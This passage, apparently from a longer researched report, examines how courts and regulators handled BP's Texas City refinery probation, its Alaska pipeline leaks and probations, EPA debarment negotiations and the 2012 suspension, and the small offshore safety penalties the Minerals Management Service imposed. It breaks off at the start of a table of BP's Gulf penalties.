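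Rosenthal was not persuaded that BP had broken the settlement. She noted that BP planned to deal with another 31 of the valves before restarting their units and was working to evaluate many of the rest. The settlement set no deadline for individual repairs, and OSHA considered the schedule for the safety instruments reasonable. OSHA had also told the court that it had no evidence of a current violation. Rosenthal agreed with Sawyer that the original audit had not properly covered pressure relief, but she credited OSHA with catching the omission. She thought a monitor would add little because the court lacked the expertise to settle technical disputes between a monitor and BP.

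Her confidence in OSHA now looks misplaced. The agency gave its assurance in 2008, before it began its full check of the settlement in May 2009. Sawyer had criticized BP's slow progress on relief valves and safety instruments, and the 270 notices that OSHA issued that October covered those same two subjects. But this history also helps BP's defense, because OSHA, the prosecutors and the judge had all seen a schedule that ran to 2012, and none of them had treated it as a breach.

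### When OSHA alleged a breach

Before the September 2009 deadline, OSHA warned BP that unfinished work would violate the 2005 settlement. Complying with it was part of BP's plea deal (Claims Journal, 2009). It was then up to the Justice Department to act. Prosecutors had told Rosenthal in October 2008 that if OSHA found BP out of compliance, they would "come into the court and seek a revocation of probation or extension of probation."

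After the Gulf spill, the law firm leading the victims' civil cases asked the courts to revoke BP's probation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BP victims ask court to review criminal plea [USA]*. In September 2010 the Justice Department declined to seek revocation and gave BP two more years to correct the problems, according to Truthout's *DOJ refuses to revoke BP's probation over safety violations at Texas refinery*. The trade publication ISHN reported that revocation could have exposed BP to further criminal prosecution, but that the department's reasons were still unclear.

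The wording of the deal may explain this. OSHA's settlement was due to expire in September 2009, but prosecutors and BP had assured Rosenthal that the plea extended it through the end of probation. At a hearing in February 2008, prosecutors described the end of the three-year probation as the deadline for all the OSHA work, which would have given BP until March 2012. The agreement that BP and OSHA signed in August 2010 ended on 12 March 2012, exactly three years after Rosenthal accepted the plea.

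BP was also contesting OSHA's allegations until that agreement. Prosecutors could still have brought the matter to Rosenthal, who could have held her own hearing and decided whether BP had violated its probation. Even extending the probation would have given the court more time to supervise the repairs, and she could have added the independent monitor that the victims had wanted.

The probation ended in March 2012 while BP was still negotiating with OSHA over more than 400 other alleged violations at the refinery, as Lustgarten (2012) reported for ProPublica. BP settled most of them that July.

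### The civil settlements

BP Products also settled two civil cases under the Clean Air Act. In the larger settlement, which was reached in February 2009 and had little to do with explosions, BP agreed to spend more than $161 million on pollution controls, maintenance, monitoring and management at Texas City, according to the Department of Justice's *BP Products to Pay Nearly $180 Million to Settle Clean Air Violations*. It also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and spend $6 million on a project to reduce local air pollution.

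ISHN reported that BP had failed to comply with rules on benzene, a toxic chemical in refinery waste, and with a 2001 consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. The government responded by negotiating new terms, which took the form of a sixth amendment to an earlier decree, according to the Department of Justice's *Notice of Lodging of Consent Decree Under the Clean Air Act* (2009).

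The second settlement, on 30 September 2010, did concern process safety. BP agreed to pay $15 million over fires in March 2004 and July 2005 and a leak in August 2005, which together released thousands of pounds of flammable and toxic pollutants, according to The Engineer's *BP to pay $15m for Texas City clean air act violation*. It was the largest civil penalty ever under the Clean Air Act's rules on preventing chemical accidents. The first fire happened a year before the fatal explosion. BP agreed to the penalty more than six years after that fire and five months after the Macondo blowout.

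According to the Department of Justice, this settlement brought federal fines for process-safety violations at Texas City to about $137 million. That matches the sum of OSHA's 2005 fine, the criminal fine, the August 2010 OSHA penalty and this settlement's $15 million. BP had paid about $71 million of that total before the blowout.

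## Did probation in Alaska prevent further pipeline leaks?

BP Exploration (Alaska) served two terms of probation. The first, for failing to report a contractor's waste dumping at the Endicott oil field, ended before a corroded pipeline at Prudhoe Bay leaked in March 2006, but BP neglected the pipeline throughout the term. The second followed that leak, and two years into it another BP pipeline burst. The government asked a judge to revoke the probation, which it had not done in Texas. The judge found that prosecutors had not proved the burst was a crime, and he ended the probation.

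### The Endicott conviction

The contractor at Endicott had injected paint thinner and solvents containing lead and benzene down the wells there. When BP pleaded guilty to a felony in September 1999, it admitted that it had not provided enough oversight, audits or funding for environmental management at Endicott, according to the Justice Department's *BP Exploration [Alaska] Pleads Guilty To Hazardous Substance Crime* (1999). The $500,000 fine was the legal maximum, but BP agreed to spend $22 million in total on the criminal and civil cases, including about $15 million for the nationwide environmental management system.

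The plea agreement provided for a court-appointed monitor to oversee the system during the five-year probation. According to Petroleum News, BP also agreed to change its performance bonuses to encourage employees to report environmental problems. As written, these terms were more ambitious than those of either sentence that BP companies received in 2007.

Alaska's US attorney, Nelson Cohen, told Loy (2007), in *BP fined $20 million for pipeline corrosion*, that the 2006 leaks did not violate the Endicott probation because it had already ended. The court sentenced BP in February 2000, though ABC13's *Federal judge ends BP's probation for Alaska spill* reports that prosecutors later dated the Endicott plea to February 2001. Even a five-year probation counted from the later date would have ended just before the March 2006 leak.

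BP had last sent a cleaning or inspection device through the pipeline in 1998. The probation therefore covered about five of the eight years in which BP let the corrosion develop. A court-supervised program to prevent environmental violations did not lead BP to examine the pipeline that caused the largest oil spill ever on the North Slope.

### How the corrosion went unseen

The pipelines that leaked in 2006 were oil transit lines, which carried crude oil from Prudhoe Bay to the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. BP thought they were safe from corrosion because the oil in them no longer contained much water, and they had not failed in the field's 29-year history. They made up only 16 of the 1,273 miles of pipeline that BP managed at Prudhoe Bay. BP had split its corrosion team into a town unit and a field unit, and neither took responsibility for the transit lines. *Savings undercut pipeline upkeep*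 (Loy, 2007) summarized these findings, which came from Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that BP hired after the leaks.

As the field's production declined, oil moved through the lines more slowly, so water and solids could settle out of it. The sediment sheltered bacteria from the flow of oil and from the chemicals BP added to protect the steel, and the bacteria produced acid that corroded the pipe. Investigators later cut out a section of the 34-inch pipe and found about six inches of sediment on the bottom.

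Pipeline companies deal with this by sending devices called pigs through the pipe. Maintenance pigs scrape out sediment and stagnant water, and smart pigs carry instruments that find where the wall has corroded. Representative Bart Stupak said at a hearing, published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *BP's Pipeline Spills at Prudhoe Bay* (2006), that the company that runs the Trans-Alaska Pipeline sent a cleaning pig down all 800 miles every 14 days.

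BP ran a smart pig through the western transit line in 1998 and found six areas of internal corrosion at the site of the later leak. It did not schedule another run until 2006, and it had not pigged the eastern line since 1992. BP relied heavily on ultrasonic measurements of the pipe wall and on coupons, small metal samples that show how fast corrosion is proceeding. Neither method could reach the buried sections where caribou crossed the western line.

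BP had some reason to be wary of pigs. By 2006 the lines held so much sediment that a pig might have become stuck and blocked the flow of oil, and loosened solids could have clogged equipment on the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. But this problem grew worse the longer BP put off cleaning.

In early 2006 the corrosion made an almond-sized hole in the western line. Oil probably leaked for about five days, according to the Justice Department's *Prosecution of Environmental Crimes by the Environment and Natural Resources Division* (2007). The leak-detection system, which worked well only if the pipe was clean, did not give adequate warning. On 2 March a BP worker driving nearby smelled the oil, which had spread under the snow. The leak spilled 212,252 gallons (5,054 barrels) over about two acres of tundra and the edge of a frozen lake.

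On 15 March the federal pipeline regulator ordered BP to run smart pigs through both transit lines. In early August BP found severe corrosion and a small leak, of about 1,000 gallons, on the eastern line, and began shutting down the field. *BP Alaska North Slope Pipeline Shutdowns* (Parfomak, Congressional Research Service, 2007) reported that officials initially expected the shutdown to cut total US oil supplies by about 2.6%. But BP kept part of the field running and restored nearly all its output by early December.

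Before the leaks, federal rules did not fully cover low-pressure lines like these. The federal regulator began extending its full rules to them after Congress reauthorized the pipeline-safety law in December 2006. Until then, BP had largely decided for itself how often to inspect the lines.

### What BP knew, and why it did not act

Prosecutors said BP had ignored "many red flags and warning signs" of corrosion. BP knew that sediment was collecting, that slower flow and changes in the oil could encourage corrosion, and that dirty pipes would weaken leak detection. The 1998 inspection had also found corrosion where the line later failed. At the 2006 hearing, Representative Greg Walden said there was evidence that employees had warned the company about the lines.

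About five years before the hearing, a consulting firm working for Alaska had also warned in a draft report that only smart pigging could fully show internal and external corrosion, according to Michigan Public (2006). In October 2004, a law firm hired by BP reported intimidation and harassment by senior managers in the corrosion group, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *House hearing uncovers BP corrosion personnel issues*. This may have made employees in that group less willing to report problems.

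Prosecutors blamed cost-cutting. They estimated that BP had saved $9 million over several years by not regularly cleaning and inspecting the two lines, according to Petroleum News' *BP pleads guilty to Clean Water violation*. But BP's annual budget for corrosion work had risen 80% since 2001, to $74 million in 2006, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP describes Prudhoe Bay pipeline anticorrosion work*. Booz Allen found that budget targets had forced the corrosion team to make tradeoffs, but that more money alone would not have prevented the leaks.

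These accounts are compatible. BP spent mostly where it expected corrosion, and it expected little in the transit lines. BP America's chairman, Robert Malone, told Congress in May 2007 that the corrosion team might not have spent extra money on those lines because it was confident that its system worked. According to *US House cites similar problems with BP pipeline, refinery* (Snow, 2007), Booz Allen also found that BP Alaska's health, safety and environment program focused on workplace safety, so its assessments of major accidents left out corrosion in the transit lines.

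This kind of failure is hard to deter with fines. A larger expected penalty gives a company a reason to spend more on risks it recognizes, but BP had wrongly classed these lines as low-risk. BP still deserves blame for the error, because the 1998 inspection gave it good reason to look again. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, told Congress that nearly all the root causes of the Alaska leaks had "strong echoes in Texas City", including budget pressure and poor communication of lessons from earlier problems.

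### The 2007 plea

On 29 November 2007 BP pleaded guilty to negligently discharging oil, a misdemeanor under the Clean Water Act. Judge Ralph Beistline sentenced it to three years' probation and ordered it to pay a $12 million fine, $4 million in restitution to Alaska and $4 million for Arctic environmental research. He told the company to give high priority to maintenance "and maybe a little less priority on profits." Prosecutors did not charge BP over the August leak because it had responded immediately and cooperated with the investigation, according to WaterTech Online's *British Petroleum Exploration (Alaska) pleads guilty to violation of Clean Water Act* (2007).

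The fine was 24 times the Endicott fine, but the second sentence was otherwise milder. The charge was a misdemeanor instead of a felony, the probation was two years shorter, and its special conditions covered only the North Slope. The Texas City fine was set at twice BP's estimated savings. The same formula would have produced an $18 million fine in Alaska, although the restitution and research payments brought the actual total to $20 million.

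Scott West, a former EPA criminal investigator, thought prosecutors should have sought felony charges against senior officials, according to ProPublica's *BP probation officer asks judge to revoke probation*.

The plea gave BP an incentive to repair its pipelines, because it could shorten its probation to one year by making enough progress. BP replaced all 16 miles of transit line and added a leak-detection system, and it said it spent more than $500 million on the work. BP also had strong commercial reasons to do this, since the August shutdown had halved production at the country's largest oil field.

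Corrosion remained a problem elsewhere on the North Slope. ProPublica reported that an internal BP document from October 2010 listed at least 148 pipelines with an "F" rank for corrosion. BP's spokesman replied that a pipeline could keep that rank for some time if its condition was stable.

### The price per barrel

BP did not fully comply with the federal order of March 2006, so the pipeline regulator referred the matter to the Justice Department, which sued in March 2009. BP settled on 3 May 2011 for a $25 million civil penalty. The Justice Department's *BP Exploration Alaska to Pay $25 Million Penalty for Alaskan North Slope* called this the largest per-barrel penalty for any oil spill up to then. The two leaks totaled about 5,078 barrels, so the penalty was about $4,923 a barrel.

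That was well above the Clean Water Act's ordinary limit of $1,100 a barrel. The EPA's *BP North Slope Clean Water Act Settlement* (2011) calls the oil-spill part of the penalty a gross-negligence penalty, for which the limit was $4,300 a barrel.

| Measure | Total for 5,078 barrels | Per barrel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum | $5.6 million | $1,100 |
| Part of the settlement for the spills and spill-prevention failures | $20.05 million | $3,948 |
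| Gross-negligence maximum | $21.8 million | $4,300 |
| Whole settlement | $25 million | $4,923 |

The whole settlement exceeds even the higher maximum because $4.95 million of it was not for the oil. The government had also accused BP of removing asbestos improperly during the repairs and of failing to carry out the 2006 order on time. The rest of the settlement comes to $3,948 a barrel, but that includes some money for failures in spill prevention, so the best estimate of the penalty for the spilled oil is a little lower.

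BP denied liability and said the agreement set no per-barrel penalty, according to ENR's *BP Agrees to $25-Million Pact To Settle Alaska Crude-Oil Spills*. Karen Loeffler, by then Alaska's US attorney, said BP had admitted cutting corners. Because BP settled, the government did not have to prove gross negligence in court. BP had admitted only ordinary negligence in the criminal case.

The settlement also covered far more of BP's network than the probation had. BP had to create a program to find and repair corrosion and other defects across about 1,600 miles of North Slope pipeline, at an estimated cost of $60 million over three years. *BP, feds settle* (Loy, 2011) reported that BP had to list all its pipelines, inspect them on a fixed schedule and repair faults within set times. It also had to hire an independent contractor, with access to its data, employees and facilities, to report to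 the government on its compliance. These terms came five years after the spill and a year after the Macondo blowout.

### The Lisburne spill

The 18-inch pipeline that burst during the second probation served the Lisburne field, next to Prudhoe Bay. It carried a warm mixture of oil, water and gas from wells to a processing plant. A parallel 24-inch line ran between the same two points. In late May or June 2009, flow through the smaller line stopped. Operators did not notice because the larger line kept delivering as much oil as the plant expected.

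A temperature sensor on the smaller line did register the change and set off low-temperature alarms for 165 days. But BP had classed the alarm as "informational", which meant operators did not need to respond. They discovered the blockage around 14 November. Ice and hydrates, which are ice-like solids made of water and gas, had formed in the line. The trapped gas built up pressure, and on 29 November, two years to the day after the sentencing, the pipe burst. It released about 13,500 gallons of oil, or nearly 46,000 gallons of fluid including water and gas.

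BP was still on probation when the Macondo well blew out almost five months later, but no one had yet asked the court to act on the Lisburne spill. In April 2010 BP's former compliance officer in Alaska, Phil Dziubinski, wrote to prosecutors and BP's probation officer that budget limits had reduced maintenance at Lisburne. He compared the plant's cost problems to those at Texas City, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2011).

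The probation officer, Mary Frances Barnes, asked the court to revoke BP's probation on 17 November 2010, less than two weeks before it was due to end. She based her case on the ignored alarms and on a 2001 accident on the North Slope, in which a frozen line in a similar looped system had burst. BP had drawn up measures to prevent a repeat of that accident. Loy reported in *BP Alaska accused of probation violation* that BP acknowledged, in its own investigation of the Lisburne spill, that it had not put those measures into effect.

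### What prosecutors had to prove

BP's probation required it to commit no federal, state or local crime. To prove a violation, prosecutors therefore had to show that BP had broken either an Alaska law against negligent pollution or the Clean Water Act. A spill or poor maintenance alone was not enough.

Prosecutors did not have to bring new charges, and they said Judge Beistline needed only to be "reasonably satisfied" that BP had broken the law. He applied the standard that governed the Texas City probation and asked whether BP had more likely than not been criminally negligent.

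The Clean Water Act claim raised another difficulty because prosecutors had to show that the oil had reached "waters of the United States". BP argued that the wetland where the oil fell did not qualify because it was not directly next to navigable water. Prosecutors asked to postpone the hearing from April 2011 to September so they could study soil, plants and water flow during the Arctic growing season, according to Loy (2011) in *BP probation hearing delayed until fall*. The hearing began on 29 November 2011, two years after the spill.

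Prosecutors argued that BP was negligent because the spill was predictable and preventable. They said that operators lacked proper training and had ignored months of alarms, and that BP should have installed some kind of flow monitor. They also called BP a "recidivist offender" whose management problems had continued since the 2006 leaks.

BP's lawyers answered that the government was judging the company with hindsight. They said the line had worked for 24 years and was in good mechanical condition, and that BP had never had such a rupture in a pipeline of that type on the North Slope. Operators were deciding how to handle the blockage when the pipe burst. BP also said that waiting for a frozen line to thaw in summer was sometimes the safest response.

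### Why the judge released BP

Beistline ruled for BP on 27 December 2011. He found that the company had followed accepted industry practice and could not reasonably have expected the rupture. Industry standards did not require a flow monitor on such a line, and experienced operators had not taken the low-temperature alarm as a sign of a blockage. He wrote that their interpretation was a mistake in hindsight but "was not unreasonable based on the state of the industry" at the time.

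The expert evidence also favored BP. Judge Beistline considered BP's employees well qualified, but the government's expert had never visited the Lisburne plant and had no experience with similar facilities. The judge relied on BP's investigation, which had found that neither corrosion nor improper maintenance caused the rupture. According to Loy's *Judge rules BP didn’t violate probation*, he added that BP had acted reasonably once it discovered the blockage and had cleaned up the spill quickly and "without regard to cost". Because prosecutors had not proved negligence, he rejected both alleged violations.

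After the 2006 leaks, the head of the federal pipeline regulator said that BP's care of the transit lines was well below what he usually saw from other operators. But at Lisburne, industry practice protected BP, because other companies were not required to monitor flow in such lines either. A court that judges a company by industry practice will have trouble punishing it for a hazard that the whole industry has overlooked, even if the company's own records describe the hazard.

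The probation also gave Beistline few ways to respond to a spill that was not a crime. A condition requiring BP to carry out the recommendations of its own accident investigations would have made its neglect of the measures from 2001 a violation in itself. Prosecutors would not have needed to prove criminal negligence or trace oil to protected water, and the probation officer could have checked compliance before anything leaked.

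Beistline wrote that there were "reasons for concern" and that he did not blame officials for bringing the case. He released BP from probation but warned that the company was "now clearly on notice" that a looped line could freeze and burst, and that he would view a similar spill differently. Prosecutors believed the 2001 rupture had already given BP that notice.

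## Why was BP not barred from federal contracts before 2010?

After the Texas City and Alaska convictions, the law automatically barred the two sites where the crimes took place from federal contracts, and the EPA could have extended the ban to the whole company. When the Macondo well blew out, the EPA was still negotiating with BP over reforms that would have made a wider ban unnecessary. The EPA lawyer who handled the case said the military depended too heavily on BP's fuel to bar the company. The Defense Department denied this, and the documents mostly support the department.

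### Two routes to exclusion

Section 508 of the Clean Water Act and section 306 of the Clean Air Act forbid federal agencies to give a convicted company any contract that it would perform at the facility where it broke the law. The company can have the ban lifted by correcting the violation. EPA's *Administrative Agreement* (2014) records that the agency disqualified BP's Prudhoe Bay facility on 26 February 2008 and the Texas City refinery on 20 March 2009.

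Neither ban had much effect on BP's government business. BP Oil International, a subsidiary that was not involved in either conviction, held six Defense Department contracts worth more than $2.1 billion, mainly for fuel, according to the consumer group Public Citizen (2010).

Officials have discretion over whether to exclude a whole company. One ground for exclusion is an offense showing a lack of business integrity that "seriously and directly affects the present responsibility" of the contractor. Present responsibility means that the government can trust the company now, so a company with a bad record can avoid exclusion by showing that it has reformed.

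The law firm McGlinchey's *BP Temporarily Banned From New Contracts With U.S. Government* sets out how the forms of exclusion differ:

| | Facility disqualification | Suspension | Debarment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Conviction under one of the two acts | Adequate evidence and an immediate need to protect the government | Proof that misconduct more likely than not occurred and warrants exclusion |
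| Reach | The facility where the violation occurred | Up to the whole company | Up to the whole company |
| When the company can contest it | No hearing needed before the ban begins | After it takes effect | Before it takes effect |
| Usual limit | Until the company corrects the violation | 18 months | Three years |

Excluding a company from federal contracts is meant to protect the government as a customer. When the EPA suspended BP in 2012, it told the company in its notice that "suspension is not imposed for the purpose of punishment" (Loy, 2012, *U.S. suspends BP federal contracting*). Officials had to judge how BP was likely to behave in future, and could not use debarment simply as a harsher penalty than a fine.

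In deciding whether to bar a company from federal contracts, the EPA considered how often incidents occurred, whether they formed a pattern, and how the company's attitude and procedures had changed. Robert Meunier, a former EPA debarment official who helped write the agency's rules, told ProPublica (2010) that officials would ask whether BP had made isolated, perhaps unlucky mistakes or had consistently shown contempt for regulation.

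### The first agreement

Jeanne Pascal, a senior EPA debarment lawyer in Seattle, began working on BP in 1998, during the Endicott waste-dumping case. ProPublica's *Furious Growth and Cost Cuts Led To BP Accidents Past and Present* (2010) gives the fullest account of her dealings with the company, based on her recollections and on emails and letters. BP declined to comment for the article.

Pascal usually settled such cases by letting the company keep its contracts if it accepted conditions that the EPA could check. BP's Alaska company agreed to a five-year settlement of this kind in October 2000. It promised a "revised corporate attitude" and said it would not punish employees who reported environmental concerns. It also agreed that its director of health, safety and environment would report directly to the head of the Alaska division.

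Pascal had negotiated the five-year agreement with Carol Dinkins, BP's outside lawyer. For several years BP sent Pascal monthly reports of good progress, and in 2003 it asked to end the agreement early. Workers on the North Slope heard about the request and complained to Pascal, who refused to release BP. She told Corporate Crime Reporter that about 35 employees approached her during the first agreement (*Pascal Spills It on BP, Sporkin, and the Disaster in the Gulf*, 2010). One mechanic told her in early 2004 that pipelines were badly corroded and that BP was manipulating inspection reports to hide it.

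BP investigated at Pascal's insistence, and in late 2004 its lawyers told the EPA they had found no evidence of data fraud in the corrosion program. Pascal did not believe them. She took the workers' documents to the EPA's criminal investigators and then to the Justice Department, but officials told her they could not step in until a crime or an accident occurred. The agreement ran out in 2005, and Pascal lost most of her leverage. The transit line at Prudhoe Bay leaked in March 2006.

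### The talks over a second agreement

After the 2007 pleas, Pascal sought another agreement, this time covering BP's operations across the country. Doug Suttles, the head of BP Alaska, was the company's main contact for the Alaska talks and later took charge of BP's drilling in the Gulf. By 2009 Pascal was dealing with BP's new general counsel, Jack Lynch, whom she considered honest but not in control of the decisions.

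They disagreed over who would monitor BP. Under Suttles, BP Alaska had moved its safety and environment director lower in the hierarchy, into a technical group that also had to balance maintenance against budgets. In October 2008, Pascal and her colleague Carson Hodges demanded that BP restore the old reporting line and name an employee to answer to the EPA for compliance. BP refused, and its Alaska spokesman later said the reorganization had clarified authority and strengthened the emphasis on safety.

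Pascal also wanted BP to keep its outside ombudsman, the retired federal judge Stanley Sporkin, whose office took complaints from workers. BP had hired him after the Alaska leaks and now wanted to bring the job in-house. Pascal thought workers would not trust a BP employee in that role, because some who had complained to her or Sporkin had suffered retaliation.

After further accidents in Alaska, she stopped accepting progress reports and asked for receipts showing what BP had repaired and whom it had paid. By 2009 she was asking for extra oversight in the Gulf of Mexico as well as in Alaska and Texas.

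In return, BP mostly offered assurances that it had already made far-reaching changes in safety and maintenance and that the EPA could trust it not to break the law again, ProPublica reported. BP would not discuss the talks publicly, so this account of its position comes largely from EPA officials and from emails that reporters obtained.

On 19 January 2010 Pascal and Hodges wrote to Lynch and the new president of BP Alaska about Marty Anderson, an inspection supervisor who had reported that a contractor was using uncertified inspectors on BP's pipelines. Anderson said BP had since blacklisted him. Pascal and Hodges called his treatment an example of "why EPA does not trust BP."

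*Latest Sanction Against BP Goes Beyond Gulf Spill* (Lustgarten, 2012) reported that the EPA was nearing a decision on a ban that month. Pascal had already completed debarment papers. She planned to recheck her evidence and send them to the EPA's debarment official if BP did not sign soon. But two days after the letter, she fell at work and badly injured her shoulder. She retired on 1 March, and the case passed to Hodges. The well blew out seven weeks later, and in May the EPA suspended the talks until it knew more about BP's role in the spill.

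BP therefore came close to a ban only in that one lawyer, Pascal, had nearly decided to recommend it. The debarment official still had to agree, and BP could have contested the proposal before it took effect. Pascal said in October 2010 that she would have debarred BP immediately if she had concluded, while still on the case, that its culture was corrupt.

Even a ban in January would probably not have affected the Macondo well, because BP already held the lease and discretionary bans normally apply to new business. The agreement Pascal wanted was more relevant to the well, since it would have brought BP's Gulf operations under outside scrutiny. But BP would have had to sign it long before April for that scrutiny to have any effect.

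### Did the military's need for fuel block a ban?

Pascal said she did not debar BP in 2009 because debarment would have left the EPA with no right to audit the company. A lawyer at the Defense Energy Support Center, which bought the military's fuel, had told her that BP supplied about 80% of the fuel for US forces in the Middle East. She expected that if she debarred BP, the Pentagon would obtain an exception and keep buying from it, whereas a compliance agreement would at least let the EPA audit it.

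The Defense Department gave a different account in *Embattled BP still big fuel supplier to U.S. military* (Smith, 2010). Spokeswoman Wendy Snyder said the Defense Logistics Agency, the center's parent body, had told the EPA that it had adequate procedures to protect military missions if the EPA debarred BP. Another spokeswoman, Mimi Schirmacher, said none of BP's contracts at the time directly supported operations in Iraq and Afghanistan.

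A spring 2009 email supports the department. Normand Lussier, an official at the logistics agency, wrote to Pascal's office: "You could do anything you wanted to BP and we could deal with it." He added that defense concerns should not affect her judgment. Pascal showed the email to Lynch at a meeting in Seattle to persuade him that BP was not safe from a ban. The 80% figure, by contrast, rests on her memory of what one official told her. The two officials may have disagreed, or the agency may have changed its position during the year, but the email is hard to reconcile with a Pentagon veto.

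Pascal described a warning about supply, and she continued to threaten BP with debarment into 2010. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight therefore overstates the evidence in *EPA Sends a Message With BP Suspension* when it writes that the EPA "backed off due to pressure from the Pentagon" in 2009.

BP was an important supplier to the military. In fiscal 2009 it provided 11.7% of the fuel the military bought, more than any other company. Its share was about the same in 2010, when its contracts were worth at least $980 million. In fiscal 2011 it supplied 10.35%, under contracts worth about $1.4 billion, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Mother Jones (2012) repeated a much higher figure of $2.2 billion a year, but that is close to Public Citizen's total for all six contracts and may not be an annual amount.

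A worldwide share of 12% is consistent with a much larger share in one region, so these figures cannot disprove what Pascal heard. Schirmacher's denial also did not rule out fuel deliveries elsewhere in the Middle East, or contracts that had ended before she spoke in July 2010.

Fuel sales were also a fairly small part of what BP stood to lose. A company-wide ban would have stopped it from taking new leases on federal land and waters, and BP's US wells brought in about $16 billion a year, or 39% of its global revenue from oil and gas production. The EPA had to weigh how a ban would affect jobs and energy supplies as well as the military. Pascal said that BP executives seemed sure the government would never impose a ban, and that they told her several times they had direct access to the White House.

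Their confidence had some basis. McGlinchey noted that the 100 largest federal contractors had paid more than $25 billion in penalties over 15 years. In that time, agencies suspended only four of them company-wide, none for an environmental violation, and debarred none. The EPA's reluctance to exclude BP was normal for a contractor of that size, with or without a warning from the Pentagon.

### The suspension of 2012

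The EPA suspended BP on 28 November 2012, about two weeks after the company agreed to plead guilty to crimes over the Macondo disaster. The suspension eventually covered 25 BP companies, including the parent, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA lifts post-Macondo contract suspension in agreement with BP* (2014). It came hours before the government sold new drilling rights in the Gulf, but the government had already granted BP more than 50 Gulf leases in the two and a half years since the blowout.

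BP kept its existing leases and contracts. The Regulatory Review's *EPA Bars BP from Bidding on Government Contracts* reported that these included military contracts worth more than $2 billion that were due to expire within two years. The military could also ask for exceptions, because an agency head may approve a contract with a suspended company for "compelling reasons." On 7 December, nine days into the suspension, the head of the Defense Logistics Agency authorized fuel purchases from BP's aviation subsidiary at commercial airports where it was the only supplier.

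In 2013 the agency's fuel office, DLA Energy, sought a further exception for an airport in Romania that US forces used to move troops and equipment. Its *Compelling Reasons Determination Request* estimated that a three-year BP contract would cost about $17.4 million. The military could already buy BP's fuel there without a contract, but it would pay 25 cents more per gallon, or about $1.2 million over three years, and would have no guaranteed supply. If demand rose to 200,000 gallons a day, the extra cost could reach $18.2 million a year.

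Elsewhere the Pentagon bought less from BP. Bloomberg's *BP Is Biggest Loser Among U.S. Government Contractors* reports that the Pentagon withdrew more than $400 million committed to BP contracts and let them expire, although agencies usually extend a contract when they have not bought the minimum amount. This fits Lussier's assurance that the military could cope. But it doesn't fully show whether the military could have coped in 2009, because operations in Iraq and Afghanistan had shrunk since then and BP was still supplying fuel under older contracts.

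The ban did not seem to worry BP's chief executive, Bob Dudley. In remarks quoted by the Center for Progressive Reform, he said that BP had more than 700 lease blocks in the Gulf and that the loss of military fuel sales "is not distracting us from what we do."

In August 2013, after the EPA decided to continue BP's suspension from federal contracts, BP sued in federal court in Texas. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups supported the challenge, arguing that the EPA could not exclude affiliates around the world that had no connection to the misconduct. They also objected to the EPA's separate decision in February 2013 to apply the automatic ban to the headquarters of BP's Gulf company. A ban limited to the Macondo well would have had no effect because the well had already been sealed.

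The EPA responded in November by proposing full debarment. The two sides settled on 13 March 2014, days before another Gulf lease sale, and BP dropped its suit. No court ruled on how far the EPA could extend a ban through a corporate group. BP could have raised the same objection to a company-wide ban in 2010, when only two subsidiaries had been convicted.

### What BP agreed to in 2014

The EPA agreement ran for five years and settled the suspension as well as the facility bans from 2008 and 2009. BP had already sold the Texas City refinery when it made the agreement. BP p.l.c. guaranteed that its subsidiaries would comply, which bound the parent company to terms that earlier settlements had placed only on individual companies.

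Many of the conditions concerned management. BP had to keep an ethics and compliance office that did not report to the operating businesses, prohibit retaliation against people who raised concerns, and maintain a reporting line that accepted anonymous reports. It also had to keep tying senior executives' pay in its US businesses to safety performance. Two committees of the parent company's board had to continue overseeing risk.

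Other terms applied to deepwater drilling. BP had to audit new rig and cementing contractors before using them and correct any weaknesses in how they managed safety. Its Gulf company had to report injuries, overdue safety repairs and releases from equipment to its own board and to the offshore regulator. If it failed to adopt the recommendations of a court-appointed process-safety monitor, or to provide enough money and staff to carry them out, the EPA could treat that as a material breach.

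BP also had to pay for an independent auditor, acceptable to the EPA, to check its compliance every year. The EPA could inspect company records and interview US employees without a BP representative in the room. In 2009, Pascal had asked for outside checks on BP's Gulf operations, and BP accepted them four years after the blowout.

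## What had the offshore regulator done about BP in the Gulf?

Between January 2000 and the Macondo blowout, BP companies paid the Minerals Management Service (MMS) 12 civil penalties, totaling $578,000, for safety violations in the Gulf of Mexico. Two of them came after the same rig lost control of BP wells twice in 14 weeks in 2002, and MMS charged BP much less for the second incident. BP's record in the Gulf then looked good for several years. MMS approved BP's plan for the Macondo well in 2009, and there is little public evidence that it considered BP's convictions elsewhere.

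### How MMS fined companies

Congress created the offshore penalty program in 1978, with a maximum of $10,000 a day for each violation. In 1983 a lawsuit by Chevron led the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to stop seeking penalties, according to the agency's *OCS Civil and Criminal Penalties Program Chronological History*. Chevron had corrected a violation within the time MMS allowed. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 revived the program, raised the maximum to $20,000, and let MMS skip the correction period for serious threats. The maximum rose to $25,000 in 1997, $30,000 in 2003 and $35,000 in 2007.

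MMS referred the more serious violations to a reviewing officer, who decided whether to impose a penalty and could drop violations that posed no threat. In a case against Bois d'Arc Offshore, MMS dropped nine of 59 violations for that reason and fined the company $245,000 for the rest, according to *2000 Civil/Criminal Penalties*, a table kept by BOEMRE, the agency that replaced MMS in 2010.

From 1990 to 2008, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) referred 649 cases to reviewing officers and dismissed 93. Companies paid 527 penalties totaling $20,717,042, according to the agency's *OCS Civil and Criminal Penalties Status*. Its regional counts add up to 569 penalties, but on the national count of 527, the average was about $39,000. OSHA's single fine over the Texas City explosion, $21.36 million in 2005, was larger than all the penalties the offshore industry paid in those 18 years.

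The legal maximum was low, and MMS often charged far less. In 2001 Chevron paid $810,000, the largest penalty of the period, because a platform's firefighting water system had not worked for 81 days. That was $10,000 a day, when MMS could have charged $25,000. Dominion Exploration & Production paid $697,500 for running a well for 279 days after MMS had refused it permission. That was $2,500 a day, less than a tenth of the maximum.

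Even fatal accidents could cost a company very little. Ocean Energy paid $25,000 after a crane accident in 1998 killed two people.

### BP's 12 penalties

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) is now the offshore safety regulator. The penalties below come from its *2001 Civil Penalties* and its tables for 2002, 2003, 2004, 2006 and 2007.

| Date of violation | Date paid | Amount | Reason |
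|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March 2000 | 14 Feb 2001 | $20,000 | Unsafe work on a drilling line; one serious injury |
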